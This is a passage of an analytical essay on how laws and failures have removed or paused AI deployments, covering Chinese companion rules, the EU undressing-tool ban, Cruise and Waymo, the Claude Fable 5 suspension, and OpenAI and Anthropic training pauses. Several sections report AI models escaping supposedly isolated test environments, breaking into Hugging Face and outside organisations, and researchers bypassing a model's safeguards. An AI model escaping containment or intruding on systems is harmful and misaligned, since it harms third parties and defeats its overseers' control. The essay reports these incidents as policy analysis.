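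None of these studies shows that competition is responsible. That would require evidence that less supervision makes products or companies grow faster than otherwise similar ones. A company could test part of this by randomly assigning similar tasks to the same agent with or without human approval, and recording the total time, errors and losses. Researchers could then track the share of actions that agents take without approval, comparing only actions with similar stakes. If companies dropped checks as soon as they cost more than they saved, and gained customers by doing so, Gwern's account would be right. If companies kept checks even where these slowed them down, liability and regulation would be the more likely explanation. To find out whether agents replace tools, researchers would also need to see whether customers who adopt an agent use their older tools less.

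Rare losses could make such a test misleading. Suppose one action in 100,000 causes a loss of $1 million. A $2 check that catches 80% of these errors prevents an average loss of $8 per action, so it is worth paying for. But a company that runs 10,000 actions without checks has about a 90% chance of seeing no such loss, and would probably conclude that the checks were a waste of money. Competition could then favour unsupervised agents for years, until a serious failure led companies to reconsider.

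## What have laws and failures removed so far?

Since 2023, laws and failures have ended one company's robotaxi service and removed custom companions from China's largest chatbots. But no form of deployment has disappeared everywhere, and most of what stopped either came back within weeks or continued elsewhere with new limits.

On the shock view, events like these should decide which systems survive. To test that, we need to know whether each event affected a trained model, a company or a form of deployment, and what happened next. A system may be removed permanently, restricted to fewer people or purposes, redesigned, or suspended, in which case it may return much as it was. Several cases combine two of these outcomes.

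### AI companions in China and the United States

Five Chinese agencies issued rules on human-like AI services on 10 April 2026, effective 15 July. According to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*, the rules cover services that imitate a person's personality and communication style and maintain an emotional relationship with the user. They exempt ordinary customer service, work assistants and research tools. Providers must not design a service to make people emotionally dependent on it, and must remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. They may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives.

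None of this bans companions for adults, yet China's leading chatbots all dropped their "custom agents". These were characters that users set up with a few lines of text, not agents that carry out long tasks. Tencent's Yuanbao dropped them on 30 June, and *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reported on 5 July that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen would follow. Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March and Qwen about 166 million, though only some of them used companions. The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas* gives 10 July as the shutdown date for Qwen's human-like agents and 15 July for its other agent features.

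Users had about ten days' notice. Some had modelled a companion on a dead relative, and others had talked to one every day for two years. Doubao let them export their conversations until 15 October, when it was due to delete the data.

ByteDance still offers AI companions. Doubao's notice directed users to a separate app, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules*, and Just Security identifies it as Maoxiang, which ByteDance also owns. Maoxiang's mode for minors has only four characters left, all for schoolwork, but this mode is off by default. Smaller companion apps also kept running. It is unclear how many people moved to Maoxiang or a smaller app, and how many stopped using companions. Those who exported their conversations could also have pasted the text into another chatbot to produce a similar character, as people do with the personas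 Lopez describes.

The large platforms removed more than the rules required, possibly because keeping companions would have put the rest of the app at risk. Providers largely have to judge for themselves what counts as sustained emotional interaction, and the penalties go up to suspension of the service. If, for example, companions brought in 2% of a chatbot's profit, but keeping them added a 3% chance each year of losing the whole year's profit to a suspension, the company would earn more on average without them. Offering companions in a separate app puts only that app at risk.

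The companions may also have closed because they weren't making enough money. Doubao's notice mentioned only "product adjustment". Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, an article in the state-run Global Times, quote an analyst who thinks the companies may have wanted to reduce investment in businesses with limited commercial prospects, as well as to comply. If so, the companies would have closed the companions anyway to save money, and the rules made them do it sooner. But there was demand for companions, even if they earned little inside a general chatbot. ByteDance kept Maoxiang, and Just Security cites estimates that the Chinese companion market was worth 50 billion yuan in 2025 and could exceed 120 billion by 2027.

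In the United States, lawsuits had a similar but narrower effect. Character.AI, a company whose users talk to fictional characters, ended open-ended chat for people under 18 in November 2025. Families had sued it, alleging that its chatbots had harmed their children and in some cases contributed to suicides. The company gave teenagers more limited interactive stories instead, while adults could still chat freely. It made the change several weeks before California's law on companion chatbots took effect, so the threat of liability was enough to bring it about without a ban.

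### The EU's ban on undressing tools

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has banned companies from selling or operating AI systems that produce sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) adds that the ban also covers services without sufficient protection against such use.

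A website that exists to undress people in photographs therefore has nothing left to sell if it complies with the ban, while a general chatbot or image generator can add filters and keep operating. The ban followed an outcry over one such general chatbot, Grok, which had briefly let users of the social network X make undressed images of people.

The EU's ban on sexualized deepfakes removed few undressing sites on its first day. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays a Politico report, cites a German think tank's finding that nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU were still accessible. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the law, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. The finding shows that a kind of AI system can remain available after it becomes illegal, though a first-day check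 can't show what the ban will achieve after a year.

The European Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep undressing apps off their services. Pressure on these companies may work better than pursuing each site. An operator outside the EU can ignore a fine, but it will find fewer customers if app stores and search engines stop listing it.

Large companies have more reason to comply than small ones. Fines can reach €35 million or, for companies with a worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 7% of that turnover. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could have to pay €7 billion, while an anonymous operator may never pay anything. Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted by Entrevue, expects the ban at least to make large companies think harder about protective measures. The ban may therefore lead companies to redesign general systems first, while specialised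 sites disappear more slowly, if at all.

### Cruise and Waymo

Robotaxis are the best test of whether a shock removes one company or a whole kind of AI system, because two companies were running them in the same city when one had a serious accident. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car also hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its technology. Cruise then halted its driverless service nationwide.

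The robotaxi company survived for another year, until General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024, citing the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. General Motors moved the technical work from robotaxis, which are agents in the previous section's terms, into driver assistance for private cars, which is a bounded tool.

Alphabet's Waymo kept its permits and grew. Its paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, or about 11% a month (Liberal.gr, *Waymo*). On 1 September 2026, it had commercial service in 13 metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). It completed a record 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026)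 reported further expansion in late October.

The accident can't fully explain Cruise's end, since General Motors kept funding it for fourteen more months and then gave commercial reasons for stopping. But the accident and the commercial reasons are hard to separate. If Waymo was already growing by 11% a month, it more than quadrupled in those fourteen months relative to a rival that stood still. The suspension probably made Cruise much less attractive to General Motors, even if cost was the deciding factor.

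For robotaxis as a whole, the loss of Cruise's rides was temporary. Even if Cruise had been providing half of all American robotaxi rides, Waymo's growth at that rate would have replaced them in less than seven months.

Despite Waymo's success, robotaxis are not yet established. Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger, which adds to the cost of every paid ride. In March, Waymo provided 500,000 rides a week, about as many passenger trips as Uber provides in half an hour. Robotaxi service in the United States may also be more vulnerable than in 2023, when it depended on two companies. Waymo is now by far the largest operator, so suspending it would stop a larger share of American robotaxi rides than the suspension of Cruise did, although Tesla and others are trying to enter the market. Federal agencies have been investigating how Waymo's cars behave around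 school buses.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A trained model can return after being withdrawn much faster than a taxi service can. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using either model.

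Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because the order took effect at once and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. A service that already verified its users' identities could have kept its American customers. Identity checks usually bring a chatbot no advantage and probably put some people off, so they are a small example of a trait that helps in a shock but not in ordinary competition.

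The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic replied that several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. If so, the government imposed the controls on Fable 5 because it was the newest and most prominent model, not because only it could find them. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, though it reports that government researchers also considered its safeguards extremely strong.

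The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day, after a 19-day absence. Anthropic had added a stricter classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests), which the company says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and passes them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models for testing, faster reports of ways around its safeguards, and computing power for joint research. According to Fortune (2026), US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the two sides had been working to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

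Anthropic therefore changed the safeguards around the model, apparently without changing the model itself. A developer can make this kind of repair only while it controls access to the model. An open-weight model would have been much harder for the government to suspend, but its developer couldn't have added a compulsory classifier to copies already on other people's computers.

The suspension doesn't seem to have harmed the lineage for long. Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, priced 20% below GPT-6 Astra (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*). It still blocks most cybersecurity tasks but, by Anthropic's account, blocks fewer requests unnecessarily than Fable 5.1 did (Goel, *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*). Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days before the suspension, so few customers can have built their software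 around it. Anthropic might have lost more customers if companies had relied on the model for a year.

The government also put milder pressure on OpenAI. It asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

### The Hugging Face attack and the training pauses

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face resulted from a failure in a laboratory test, not in a product on sale. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI was testing a combination of models without their usual guardrails, in an environment it believed to be isolated. The models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

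OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, attributes the company's slowdown to the attack and to early evidence that the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. The main pause lasted two weeks, and GPT-6 Astra went on sale in early September.

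OpenAI paused training again that month after an agent in training used a configuration error to reach a chatbot outside its supposedly closed environment. This pause covered all of the company's most capable models, while the first covered only part of its training. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* dates the restart to 1 October. The two pauses totaled about 25 days, or 7% of a year.

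OpenAI has resumed training its most advanced models, now without any internet access, and intends to keep this restriction until it considers its safeguards adequate. A model that has practised only on simulated websites may be worse at using real ones than a competitor's model, although good simulations could make up for much of this disadvantage.

The repairs may not be complete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

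Anthropic had its own incidents, in which its models broke into outside organisations during security tests. The company reported in a post on 31 August 2026, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It has since released new models, including Fable 5.2.

None of these pauses took a model away from customers. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra in September came closest, but that model had never gone on sale.

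### What the outcomes have in common

| Case | What it hit | Trigger | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 2023–24 | One company's robotaxis | Accident, lost permits, then lost funding | Removal; Waymo kept the form going |
| Character.AI, 2025 | Open-ended chat for under-18s | Lawsuits | Removal for minors, with interactive stories instead |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | One trained model and its sibling | Export controls | Return after 19 days, with stricter screening |
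| Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, June–July 2026 | Custom companions in general chatbots | National rules | Removal there; companion apps continued |
| OpenAI, August–October 2026 | Training of its most advanced models | Security incidents and a capability warning | Return, without internet access |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Riskier training and outside tests | Security incidents | Pause of several weeks in training; new models since |
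| EU ban, December 2026 | Undressing tools | Law, after an outcry over Grok | Too early to tell; most leading sites still open on the first day |

Companies gave up a kind of AI system most readily when it was a small part of their business. Doubao and Qwen dropped companions for everyone, while Character.AI, whose whole product is conversation with characters, excluded only minors. General Motors could close Cruise and still sell cars. The undressing sites have no other product, and most of the leading ones stayed open even when the law forbade them. Seven cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that specialists keep offering a kind of system after a new law or a failure leads diversified companies to drop it.

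In these cases, trained models and training came back faster than anything else because Anthropic and OpenAI still had the weights and could change the safeguards themselves. Cruise needed a regulator's permission, public trust and an owner willing to pay for a long recovery, but its owner was no longer willing to pay.

The shocks hit some forms that ordinary competition favoured and others that it may not have. Undressing apps are the clearest example of a favoured form, because people had downloaded pornographic deepfake apps hundreds of millions of times. Companions were popular, but perhaps not profitable inside general chatbots. Cruise had never shown that it could make a profit. Fable 5 had hardly been on the market long enough to tell, although Anthropic's decision to continue the line suggests that it sold.

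The economic view helps explain why popular forms attract bans. A buyer's full cost leaves out harm to other people unless somebody makes the seller or buyer pay for it. The person in an undressed photograph isn't the customer, and neither was Hugging Face or the pedestrian in San Francisco. Laws and lawsuits can therefore remove a kind of system that was succeeding in the market, which is what Raup's wanton extinction would look like in AI. Companions are a partial exception, because their users may themselves become dependent.

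### Did large companies survive better?

ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, OpenAI, Anthropic, General Motors and Character.AI all survived their shocks. Size and other income probably helped, because a company with several products can withdraw one and keep earning from the rest. While Fable 5 was unavailable, Anthropic could still sell its older Claude models.

But size protected the companies better than their products. Cruise closed even though one of the world's largest carmakers backed it. In China, the largest platforms removed their AI companions first, while smaller apps kept operating. The rules there require a safety assessment when a service passes a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, so an app that stays small and launches nothing new attracts less scrutiny. This may change as regulators reach the smaller apps, since Chinese app stores must check that a service has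 filed its assessment before listing it.

These cases can't show that large companies survive better than small ones, because almost all of them involve well-known products. Newspapers rarely report it when a small company closes a companion app in response to a new law. Suppose a rule affects 10 large companies and 200 small ones, and 1 large company and 100 small ones close. If the press covers all the large companies but only 4 of the small ones, 2 of which closed, readers see closures at 3 of 14 companies (21%), when the actual figure is 101 of 210 (48%).

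The bias can also run the other way, because a company that adjusts its product and continues is less newsworthy than one that shuts down. Researchers could test this better by listing every companion app in the Chinese app stores before 15 July 2026, along with its size, and checking a year later which ones were still there and what had changed. They would also need to know how many similar apps disappear in an ordinary year, since many small apps fail without regulatory action.

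### Nothing yet resembles a mass extinction

Each of these shocks affected one company, one kind of product or one jurisdiction, and similar systems continued to run elsewhere. None caused heavy losses across many unrelated kinds of system at once. The Chinese rules came closest, because they led three of the country's leading chatbots to drop the same feature within about two weeks. But the chatbots kept their other functions, and ByteDance had another app ready for the people it turned away.

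The absence of a mass extinction so far is weak evidence about the future. If the chance of one is the same every year, going three years without one excludes only chances above about 63% a year, at the 95% confidence level. The present cases also happened during a boom, when investors were willing to pay for repairs and delays. A funding collapse would hit many companies at once and leave them less able to recover from a ban or an accident in the same year.

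A failure in something that many AI systems share, such as the public model repository Hugging Face, could also have wider effects than a ban on one product. If the July attack had destroyed Hugging Face's files, well-known models would have survived as copies on other computers, but thousands of obscure ones might have had no other copy and been lost, however good they were.
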